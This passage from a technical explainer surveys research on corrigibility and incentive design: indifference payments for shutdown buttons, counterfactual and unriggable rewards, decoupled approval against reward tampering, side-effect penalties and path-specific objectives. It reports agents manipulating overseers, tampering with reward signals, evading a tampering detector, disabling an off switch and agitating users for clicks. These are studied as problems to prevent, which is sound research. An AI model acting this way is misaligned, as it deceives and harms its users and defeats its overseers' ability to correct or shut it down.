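
They then prove that each kind of indifference produces these properties under certain conditions, provided the penalty for disobeying is large enough.

| Condition | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| The person stays vigilant | Under the plans the agent prefers | Under the plans the agent prefers |
| The agent can still obey | After any first step it might prefer | Under at least one available plan |
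| Both instructions remain possible | Under every plan | No such condition |
| Shutdown is harmless | Under every plan | Under the plans the agent prefers |
| What the agent obeys | Any request that actually arises | Any request, even one it would never normally receive |

Utility indifference needs the stronger condition on obedience because the agent doesn't prepare for a button press. If the first step it prefers is to build machinery that nobody can stop, it cannot obey later.

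Both methods rely heavily on the vigilance condition, but neither guarantees that it holds. In one counterexample, a person is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue. They ask for exactly what they want unless the agent manipulates them, in which case they sometimes fail to ask for a shutdown they would have wanted. Manipulation also increases the agent's reward for its normal task.

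Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever the person says. The person's expected utility is −¼, compared with 0 if the agent shut down. As with Carey's button, the agent gains from the manipulation itself rather than from its effect on the request, so indifference to the request doesn't prevent the manipulation.

Carey and Everitt also propose making obedience, vigilance and caution strict constraints on whatever the agent maximises. This guarantees all three if any available policy satisfies them. But vigilance and caution depend on what the person really values, and designers who could specify that could tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or training the agent to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

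### Several changes and several agents

People are unlikely to get an agent's goal right with a single correction, and the agent can receive a payment for each correction they make. Suppose that at some moment its original goal is worth 10, a second goal is worth 4 and a third is worth 7. The change to the second goal brings a payment of 6, and the change to the third brings a payment of −3. The agent's total is the value of the third goal plus both payments, 7 + 6 − 3 = 10, the same as if nothing had changed. The payments telescope, as potential-based terms do.

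Compensating payments are harder to use with several agents, because a payment that makes an agent indifferent to its own interruption doesn't make it indifferent to the interruption of others. *Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) gives the example of two self-driving cars training on an icy track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it, so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. The other car then learns to force it onto the ice, because a braked rival is easy to beat.

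Suppose winning is worth 1, and Car 2 has a 40% chance of winning. If it forces Car 1 onto the ice, it is certain to win. Armstrong's solution is to pay every agent the difference whenever any agent's reward changes:

| | Expected reward before | Expected reward after braking | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Neither car now gains by forcing itself or its rival onto or off the ice. Armstrong proves the general result by working backwards from the last step, as Holtman did for a single agent. Each agent behaves as though everyone's current reward functions will stay the same.

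But each payment now depends on how all the agents would behave, both with and without the change. In a comment on the post, David Manheim objects that designers would need to know a lot about every agent, and that a new agent joining later could end the others' indifference. Manheim also doubts that the agents always have a single best way to behave. In the two-agent game described earlier, the equilibria are worth 9 and 10, so a payment based on the wrong one would be off by 1.

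### Is the switching problem solved?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both worked on the 2015 paper, revived the question of whether any of this works. The book's online supplement, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, describes an AI that should switch from one utility function to another when someone presses a button, and presents this as an unsolved puzzle.

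Yudkowsky and Soares first consider scaling the two functions so that the AI expects the same from each. This fails once the AI's prospects change, as any fixed payoff would. They say another, unspecified idea amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI would manage the news by frightening its users after every setback. In a footnote, they limit this criticism to some of the ideas they have seen. Yudkowsky and Soares report that mathematicians at several workshops, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, didn't find a really good solution, but they don't consider the search exhausted.

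The reader who proposed Bob's walk across London replied that utility indifference, with the known fix for the problem of managing the news, fully solves the narrow problem of switching goals. The reader wondered why the book seemed to treat that narrow problem as unsolved.

The reply is right about the narrow problem. Bob's payment already reflects any traffic delay, so he gains nothing by frightening Alice into pressing the button after a delay. The criticism in the supplement applies to the 2015 formula but not to this version. Holtman's proof and simulations support the same conclusion for planning agents whose estimates are consistent.

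However, the supplement also requires the AI to preserve the code that switches its goals and to install the same button on any robots it builds. The reply covers all of the five requirements from 2015 except the one about successors. Yudkowsky and Soares also have that requirement in mind, and the payment alone doesn't meet it. An AI with Bob's incentives would leave the button off a new robot if that saved a second's work.

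Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to know how an AI could keep learning what people want without disabling the mechanism that teaches it or manipulating the people it learns from. They now wish they had called this the preference-learning problem. Armstrong's series of payments lets people change an agent's goal many times, but gives the agent no reason to make sure they choose the right one. Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell its programmers about the fault, but an agent with only the compensating payment has no incentive to do either.

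## Can reward depend on what would have happened instead?

A compensating reward lets an agent influence an event but cancels whatever the agent gains by doing so. Designers can instead make the reward depend on something the agent cannot influence, such as what would have happened if it had followed a different policy.

### Events an agent can rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its probability is the same under every policy the agent could follow, whatever has happened so far. For example, an agent that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert can rig whether a guest has one, but not whether the guest is over 18.

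An agent can still find out about an unriggable event. Suppose a robot is two-thirds sure that a guest is an adult. Checking the guest's ID will raise this probability to 1 or lower it to 0, but on average it stays at 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3.

If an agent gets one reward when an unriggable event happens and another when it doesn't, it gains nothing by trying to change the event. But most events that designers want to use, such as a button press or a wristband, are riggable, so they need an unriggable substitute.

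### The wristband robot

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's numerical example, their concert robot hands out wristbands at the door and serves drinks later. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult two times in three. The robot can give a guest a wristband, withhold it, or check the guest's ID, which lowers its reward by 1. People then check one guest in a hundred. If the robot has made a mistake, they correct the wristband and the robot loses 1. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving one without.

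Each reward works well alone. With only the door reward, the robot sorts guests by appearance, and with only the bar reward, it serves the guests who have wristbands. The trouble comes from adding them together. If the robot sorts honestly, it misjudges a third of the guests and people catch 1% of those mistakes, which costs it 1/300 on average. Half the guests reach the bar with a wristband, so the total is

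½ − 1/300 = 149/300 ≈ 0.50.

If the robot gives everyone a wristband, half of them are mistakes, and people catch one mistake for every 200 guests. The robot loses 1 for that guest and sells no drink, but it earns 1 from each of the other 199:

199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

So it gives everyone a wristband. People would have to check far more guests, or penalize mistakes far more heavily, to make honest sorting worthwhile for it.

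### What a default policy would have done

The solution mentioned earlier bases the drinks reward on whether the guest would have had a wristband under a default policy of checking every ID. The designers use this policy only to define the reward. The robot never has to follow it, and would do poorly if it did, because each check reduces its reward by 1.

The calculation has two parts. From everything the robot has seen, it works out how likely each possible starting state is (here, whether the guest is an adult). Then it works out how likely a wristband would be from each of those states under the default policy:

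P(would have a wristband) = Σ P(start | history) × P(wristband | start, default policy)

Neither factor depends on what the robot does next, so the substitute event is unriggable. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this for any event and any default policy, provided the agent has a model of how the world would develop under that policy. In the robot's case, the formula reduces to the probability that the guest is an adult. The robot gives wristbands to guests who look adult and later serves those it believes to be adults.

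The disadvantage is that the actual wristband no longer affects the reward. Suppose a staff member cuts the wristband off an adult who has had too much to drink. Checking IDs at the door would have given that guest a wristband, so the robot still gains by serving them. People who want to control the agent through the event itself, as they do with a shutdown button, need a different method.

### Counting only the cases people check

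The robot's drinks reward is 1 for serving an adult whom people have checked, −1 for serving a minor they have checked, and 0 for serving anyone else. The robot doesn't know which guests people checked. But a guest who still has the wristband the robot gave them cannot be a checked minor, because people would have removed it. If that guest looked adult, there is a 2/299 chance that they are a checked adult, so the expected reward for serving them is 2/299. A guest without a wristband cannot be a checked adult but might be a checked minor, so the expected reward for serving them is negative. The robot therefore serves only guests with wristbands, but it earns no extra drinks reward by handing out more of them.

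Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a causal counterfactual. In general, designers choose one substitute for the event happening and another for it not happening, and attach a reward to each. Once the event is certain to happen, or certain not to, whatever the agent does, the agent behaves as if the matching reward were its only goal. The theorem has four conditions:

- Both substitutes are unriggable.
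- Each is never more likely than the event it replaces, even under the policy that makes that event least likely.
- Each is statistically independent of the reward attached to it.
- The agent is never certain that neither has happened.

The last condition is easy to break. If the robot learned that people never check guests who arrive by coach, it would get no reward from serving those guests and have no reason to obey their wristbands. Taylor's die, which rarely but unpredictably takes control of a shutdown button, has to stay hidden for the same reason.

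### Acting as if an event could not happen

Designers can also make the robot act as if people checked every guest. An agent that believes a coin can never land heads will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent that knows the coin is fair but gets the same fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, because only the tails cases affect its choices. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that these two agents always behave alike if the event is unriggable. They call the result effective disbelief.

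The robot is meant to disbelieve that people don't check the guest. When they don't, its whole reward, from the door and the bar, becomes zero. The table gives the total reward it expects from each choice at the door, in three-hundredths of a unit, if it then acts optimally at the bar.

| Basis of the reward | Guest looks adult: give | Guest looks adult: withhold | Guest looks under 18: give | Guest looks under 18: withhold |
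|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual wristband | 298 | 0 | 296 | 0 |
| Result of a default ID check | 100 | 98 | −2 | 0 |
| Checked guests only | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Acting as if people check everyone | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All three changes make it best to withhold wristbands from guests who look under 18, but the margins are small. In all three cases, if the robot got even 1/100 of a unit per wristband for some other reason, it would go back to giving them to everyone.

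Effective disbelief also leads the robot to make bad bets like those described earlier, because it ignores any losses on guests whom people don't check. If the robot could influence whether people checked, the fixed reward would work like a fixed payoff for shutdown, giving it a reason to cause or prevent checks.

### Agents that learn what to want

Many systems learn their reward function from people while already acting on it, so what they learn becomes another event they might rig. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever the first parent asked says. A child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child who wants to be a doctor gets a reward of 1 for becoming one.

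If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask, so the learning process is riggable. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because their answer is a fact about the world that the child can discover by asking but cannot change.

In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child's expected goal is then the same whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But the choice of parent still affects which goal the child ends up with. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that this kind of influence can be harmful. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its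 side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, though it may be defined over a larger set of environments. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour. This result offers only limited reassurance, because it also applies to the chess agent.

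Riggable processes are worse, because they can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by the standards of every goal it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up wanting. A child who knows the answers in advance still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet a would-be banker and a would-be doctor would both rather not lose that 1. An agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of choice, but for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to make one.

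The remedy is again a default policy. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the reward itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that somebody would have written if the agent had not been turned on, it can still write in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so.

The test takes place in a small grid, with the father one square west of the agent, the mother two squares east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal.

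| What the parents say | Standard agent | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent | Its correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Either, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |
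| Either, but they agree | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent knows what its parents would say and avoids asking them, because until it asks it counts the money at half value, which is 5, and asking would leave it with a goal worth only 1. In the first row, it makes a pointless trip because its goal doesn't become "banker" until it hears them say it.

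The comparison is designed to favour the counterfactual agent, because it defines the mother as right. If the father were the better judge, the default would give the wrong answer. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that any process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. To make a process unriggable, designers must decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

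### Corrections to the reward function

An agent may also be able to alter the program that calculates its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area on a grid. People want diamonds, but the program wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program directly by stepping on two squares, and an ordinary agent does this so that it is rewarded for both rocks and diamonds.

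Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the agent according to the program that would have resulted if it had followed a safe default policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent can predict that the user would have made the program reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds and gains nothing by changing the actual program. Path-specific objectives use similar comparisons to block one causal route to the reward at a time.

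They show that such an agent's only reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about the counterfactual one. This depends on three assumptions:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It contains no information about how the world works.
- The reward at each moment depends on the state of the world and not on the current settings of the program.

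The first assumption fails if other agents can read the program, for instance, because the agent might then rewrite it to seem more cooperative.

The agent must also be able to learn how people update its reward, and people must update it the same way in the actual world as in the imagined one. The agent would not need a default policy if it treated people's updates as evidence about what they really want. But designers would then have to specify how likely each update is for each thing people might want, and the agent could not check these likelihoods against experience because it never observes what people really want.

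One drawback is that the agent may look for information by bad means, such as interrogating the user. Another is that it may ignore a genuine correction that people would not have made under the default policy. For example, if the default is to stand beside the user, and people notice a flaw only because the agent did something unexpected instead, the agent has no reason to accept their correction. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent plan as if its learning process will never change, so that it has no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it goes wrong.

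### Asking about one action and taking another

A default policy is hard to use if nobody can predict what would have happened under it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for such predictions. A supervisor scores how desirable an action is, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent learns to take the highest-scoring action. The agent is myopic, so it has no reason to set up opportunities to tamper with later scores, but an action that tampers with its own score still gets a high one.

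Uesato and colleagues therefore have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

For example, suppose work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An ordinary learner gets 1 for work and 10 for tampering. Now suppose the agent takes each action half the time and separately picks which action to ask about. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50% chance that it is tampering, which adds 5 to the score on average. Work then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

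With policy gradients, a kind of policy search, the average update is then exactly what it would have been without tampering. Uesato and colleagues also prove that in a version of Q-learning, the differences between the agent's estimates for any two actions converge to the true differences in approval. The agent doesn't need a model of the environment for this, but the supervisor needs to understand the environment well, because they have to judge the long-term effects of actions that the agent often doesn't take.

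Both proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every question, so they don't cover an action that improves only its own score, such as persuading the supervisor that persuasion is good. Uesato and colleagues think this condition is too strong for many real situations, but suspect the method often works without it.

The test used a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks records its score. The agent can push the blocks.

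| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that cannot be changed | 6% | 14.8 |

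Agents whose reward was out of reach still moved the blocks in 6% of episodes, which suggests that the best decoupled agent's remaining 6% was accidental. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from myopic approval, and decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by at least half. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether human supervisors could provide scores that good.

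The penalty for detected tampering failed in the way Arbital's story about blocked strategies would suggest. The detector caught nearly all tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Systems that answer questions can use a similar separation, if people score them only on answers that nobody reads.

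### Credit within a team

Comparisons with a default are also useful when no one is trying to rig anything. If every member of a team gets the team's total score, each has the right goal but cannot easily tell how much difference its own actions make. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives the example of 168 agents that each choose a night to visit a bar, where any one agent's choice barely affects the total reward.

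A difference reward gives each agent the team's score minus the score the team would have got if that agent had taken a default action:

D = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, with this agent's replaced by the default)

Suppose a team of cleaning robots scores 1 for each different room it cleans, and all but one of the robots are cleaning six rooms between them. The last robot can help in one of those rooms, which keeps the team's score at 6, or start on a seventh, which raises it to 7. If its reward is the team's score minus what the score would have been had it done nothing, it gets 0 for helping and 1 for starting a new room. If it were rewarded for each room it cleans itself, it would get 1 either way.

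The subtracted score doesn't depend on what the robot does, so any change in its action changes its own reward and the team's score by the same amount. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this property factoredness. The other advantage is learnability, which means the reward contains less noise from the other agents' actions. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) lists the same two properties.

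In a single decision, the choice of default cannot change which action is best. If the default is to clean an eighth room, the subtracted score is 7 and the robot gets −1 or 0, which still differ by 1. Designers need the full reward function, a simulator they can reset, or a learned estimate of the reward to work out the score to subtract. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) use a learned estimate in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*. They avoid choosing a default by subtracting the average score over the actions the agent's current policy might have taken.

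Tasks with several steps are harder. Suppose that opening a gate reduces the team's reward by 1 but gives the team 10 on the next step, whatever the robot that opened it does then. If the designers calculate a new difference at each step, the robot gets −1 for opening the gate and 10 − 10 = 0 afterwards. It leaves the gate shut, although opening it would increase the team's total reward by 9. Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that their method converges to a local optimum, but the proof assumes that nothing subtracted depends on the agent's present action. This holds for the present step, but not for later ones if the action affects which states follow.

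One solution is to imagine the robot following the default from the start, so that the gate is shut in the comparison. Another is to subtract values instead of rewards, as in Counterfactual Multiagent Policy Gradients (COMA), an earlier method that Castellini and colleagues describe. But COMA has to learn the value of every combination of the team's actions, which is difficult with more than a few agents.

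### Paying an agent to undo its work

The choice of default matters much more when designers penalise an agent for departing from it. They may do this to prevent side effects they cannot list in advance, such as broken vases. The agent gets its task reward minus a penalty for the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. The agent's actions change that distance, so the penalty can change which action is best.

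*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines, the simplest of which is the starting state. In one of the test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The starting state includes the sushi, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to keep the person from eating it.

Comparing the world with what it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start solves this, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another problem. A second belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a side effect. With a penalty of 1 per step for 15 steps, the agent earns 50 − 15 = 35 if it leaves the vase safe, but nearly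 50 if it puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. In the experiments, agents with most versions of this penalty put the vase back.

The exceptions were versions that counted only permanent losses of options, because moving a vase off a belt is reversible, but in a separate test, one of these versions led the agent to disable its off switch.

The third baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on just its latest step. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the baseline includes the vase being safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. Agents with this baseline left both the sushi and the rescued vase alone.

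Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, described a case where this stepwise baseline fails. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A penalty that includes future effects counts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline instead runs from the start, the vase stays intact in the baseline, and the agent has a reason to close the door. They therefore recommend running the default from the start.

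They also give a guarantee against the kind of interference seen in the sushi example. Their agent gets extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only tasks that would also have been achievable under the default policy. If actions have predictable results, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the default policy, so an agent with no task to do has no reason to depart from it. The proof doesn't cover environments with chance events.

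The agent should close the door it opened but should not break the vase it rescued from the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that opening the door is a means to the task, whereas keeping the vase intact is its goal. A baseline that runs from the start rewards undoing both, and a stepwise baseline rewards undoing neither.

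Designers could use the first and keep rewarding the agent as long as the vase is safe. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that is still being rewarded after it finishes has a new reason to prevent its shutdown. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

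Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. A driverless car that does nothing on a winding road crashes. A stepwise penalty that uses the crash as its baseline does not penalize the car for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to specify it separately for each kind of task.

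## Can one causal route to reward be cut while the others stay?

A recommender system can get clicks because its posts interest people, because people like the service and come back, or because the posts put people in a mood to click on more. Designers who object only to the effect on mood can't just drop the reward for clicks, because that would remove the other incentives too. Penalising changes of mood would give the system an incentive to keep moods from changing at all. Designers need a way to separate one causal route to the reward from the others.

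### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues describe such routes with a causal influence diagram, which has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for the reward, and nodes for the relevant parts of the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision node means that the agent observes the other node's value before it acts.

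The diagram contains no numbers, so designers give every node except the decision a rule for calculating its value from the nodes that point to it and some random noise. They can then work out what would have happened to the same user, with the same noise, if the decision had been different.

For example, suppose a recommender shows a user one post today, and the user may come back tomorrow for another.

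| Post shown today | Chance of a click today | Chance the user returns | Mood tomorrow | Chance of a click tomorrow if the user returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News digest | 0.5 | 0.8 | Calm | 0.5 |
| Practical guide | 0.45 | 1 | Calm | 0.5 |
| Outrage post | 0.4 | 0.7 | Agitated | 0.9 |

The outrage post has the most expected clicks, 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.03, compared with 0.95 for the guide and 0.90 for the digest. In the diagram, one arrow runs directly from the post to today's click. Two longer routes lead to tomorrow's click, one through whether the user returns and the other through the user's mood.

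To test for an instrumental control incentive on mood, take the best action and change only the mood, to what it would have been after some other action. If the expected reward changes, the agent has the incentive. Here, the user sees the outrage post but has the mood the digest would have produced. Expected clicks fall from 1.03 to 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on mood. In symbols, there is an incentive on a variable X if, under every best policy, some alternative action d gives

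E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total reward and X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. Everything else still follows from the agent's real action.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* why the definition refers to the agent's own actions. The earlier criterion was only whether the agent would gain from being able to set a variable. By that criterion, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. In their main example, a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance but not on illness, because the decision does not affect illness, even though the lecturer would gain from curing sick students.

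### A path is necessary but not sufficient

Designers can often use a causal diagram to rule out an incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward.

One half of the proof covers the case where there is no such path. Then either the decision cannot affect the variable or the variable cannot affect the reward. In both cases, giving the variable the value it would have had under another action does not change the reward.

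For the other half, Carey and colleagues construct an example for any diagram that has a path. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward equals its choice, so 1 is the only optimal choice. If the variable in question had behaved as though the agent had chosen 0, the reward would have been 0. So at least one set of rules that fits the diagram gives the agent the incentive.

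Whether a path in the diagram creates an incentive depends on the rules relating its variables. If agitated users clicked no more often than calm ones, the path through mood would remain, but the recommender would gain nothing by agitating users. A diagram also cannot show how strong an incentive is. It is most useful for showing that one is absent.

Under the test for intention that Ward and colleagues use, an agent can intend an outcome only if the same kind of path exists. By that test, cutting every path through a variable removes any intention to influence it, along with the incentive to do so.

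### Delicate state

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use this criterion to change an agent's objective. They divide the world into ordinary and delicate state. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example.

A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of the possibilities, as with beliefs, or designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. They may be unable to enforce a reward because the mechanism that pays it is the delicate part. The law may forbid a reward for deliberately moving an asset's price, which can be market manipulation. Or the institution may depend on a division of roles, as when people ask a judge to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

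Leaving the delicate part out of the reward isn't enough, because the recommender can still use mood as a means to clicks.

### Scoring an action as if the delicate part had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues score each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state had developed as it would have under a default action. If a is the action, ā is the default and Z is the delicate state, the ordinary objective and the path-specific objective are

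Ordinary: E[U(a, Z(a))]

Path-specific: E[U(a, Z(ā))]

For tasks with several steps, the designers also specify a policy for the agent's later actions, so that the calculation covers one decision at a time.

With the digest as the default, the recommender scores every post as if the user would be calm tomorrow.

| Post | Today's click only | All routes | Route through mood cut |
|---|---|---|---|
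| News digest | **0.50** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Practical guide | 0.45 | 0.95 | **0.95** |
| Outrage post | 0.40 | **1.03** | 0.75 |

The path-specific recommender chooses the guide. It still gets credit for bringing people back, and it gets none for agitating them.

Farquhar and colleagues begin the proof by removing every arrow from the action to the delicate state, and every arrow through which the ordinary state could pass the action's influence to it. No directed path then runs from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so by the criterion the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that state.

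They then use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of an action's effect along chosen routes. This definition replaces each value that a deleted arrow used to carry with the value it would have had under the default action. The action is no longer connected to the delicate state, so the whole delicate state takes its default values, which gives the formula above. (Pearl's effect also subtracts the reward expected under the default, but that amount is the same for every action.) An agent that maximizes this score in the real world therefore behaves like an ordinary agent in a world without the deleted arrows.

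In the real world, the agent's posts still affect people's moods, but the agent is indifferent to how. It ignores mood changes that would reduce clicks as well as those that would increase them. If agitated users clicked less often than calm ones, an ordinary recommender would have an incentive to keep its users calm. The path-specific recommender would have no such incentive, because it would still score the outrage post at 0.75.

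Myopic training is blunter, because it cuts every route to reward that passes through the future. In the table, a recommender that counts only today's click chooses the digest and ignores whether people come back. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent myopic but adds an overseer's far-sighted approval, as decoupled approval does. It uses the same path criterion to show that the agent has control incentives on the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has control incentives on all of them. A language model trained this way that writes the tests for its own program would have no reason to write easy ones so that it can pass them later. But it could still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

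### What the default can be

A path-specific objective requires an estimate of what the delicate state would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one.

| Baseline | Assumption about the delicate state | When designers can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | It develops as it would if the agent followed a trusted policy | They can simulate the whole system |
| State | It follows a rule for how it usually changes | They know its usual course |
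| Fixed | It stays as it is now | They can record it and expect little change |

The policy baseline is the most principled, and the other two are approximations. All three remove the incentive as long as the agent's action does not affect the estimate, even indirectly. For example, if designers estimated a user's mood from the user's latest clicks, the agent could affect the estimate through the clicks, and the incentive would return.

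Several earlier offsets fit this scheme. Farquhar and colleagues classify counterfactual reward functions and decoupled approval as policy baselines, where the delicate state is the machinery that produces the reward. For recommenders, Everitt and colleagues proposed using a model of users' original opinions, which is a fixed baseline.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a very small task, in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is always open, but the ice cream melts before the agent arrives, so the reward is 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can clear the way by pushing the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself. The person's position is the delicate state.

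With a fixed baseline, the agent scores its options as if the person will stay on the path. The short way is then worth nothing, whether or not the agent pushes first, so it goes the long way.

| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward if each push cost 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

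The last column gives what the designers would have wanted if they had known how large a penalty to put on a push. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in a task this simple, the designers could have just added the penalty. They use the example to show how the objective works when nobody can specify the right penalty.

The agent that sometimes acts at random is the most informative. The gap between its two totals implies that it pushed the person into the river in about 5% of runs. After that, the fixed baseline became "in the river", and the agent took the short way for 10. It had no incentive to plan such an accident, because the score it used to choose its first step was calculated as if the person would stay put. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since an agent that refused the short way after an accident would earn less without helping anyone.

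But the agent also has no reason to be careful. If a clumsier way of walking took less effort but made accidental pushes more likely, it would still score higher under the objective.

The choice of baseline still affects how well the agent does. If designers wrongly assumed the person was in the river, the agent would score the short way at 10 and keep trying to take it while the person blocked the path.

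### Recommenders that change their users

The second experiment used a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a study of how learning programs come to change the people or data they are learning about. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that exist and those that a training method can detect. A recommender trained only to predict the next click cannot learn that the posts it shows today make users more predictable next week, but it may learn this if a second layer of training is added.

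The second layer studied is population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, then randomly adjusts the copies' settings. Learners that happen to make their own future easier score better and get copied.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its present reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1, so a myopic agent should always defect. Agents with ordinary training almost always defected, but those trained with population-based training and large populations often learned to cooperate.

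The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any benefit it has prepared goes to a competitor. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, but with 10 learners and selection after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

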